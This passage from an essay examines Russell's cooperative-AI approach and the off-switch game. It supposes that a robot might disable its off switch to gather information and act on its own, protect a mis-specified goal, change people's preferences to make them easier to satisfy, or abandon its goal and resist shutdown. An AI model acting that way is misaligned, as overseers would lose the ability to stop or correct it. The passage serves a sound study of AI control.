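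A defender of Russell's approach can say that this is how a good assistant should behave, because a robot that knows what people want has less need to ask. But a robot can be confident and wrong. Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, so it might misread them. If it starts by assigning the truth zero probability, no amount of evidence will correct it. A very capable robot may also propose plans that no human can properly assess. The human in the game knows what the action is worth to her, but a real person might have to guess, and the robot would have good reason to expect mistakes.

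Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want wouldn't know which action to suggest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so it may be greater still for machines that will act in the world at large.

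They also acknowledge that the robot's only source of information in the game is the human at the switch. If the robot could learn about her preferences in other ways, it might disable the switch first, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to act. It would still be trying to do what was best for her, but she could no longer stop it.

Russell's machine has a fixed goal too. It can revise its beliefs about what people prefer, but not its goal of satisfying those preferences. If the finality argument is right, the machine will protect that goal, along with any mistake in how the designers defined it. The designers would have to decide whose preferences count, what to do when people disagree, and how to handle preferences that change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists these as open problems and warns that a machine might have an incentive to change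 people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If Totschnig is right instead, the machine might one day abandon the goal of satisfying people's preferences, and it would then have no reason to leave its off switch alone.
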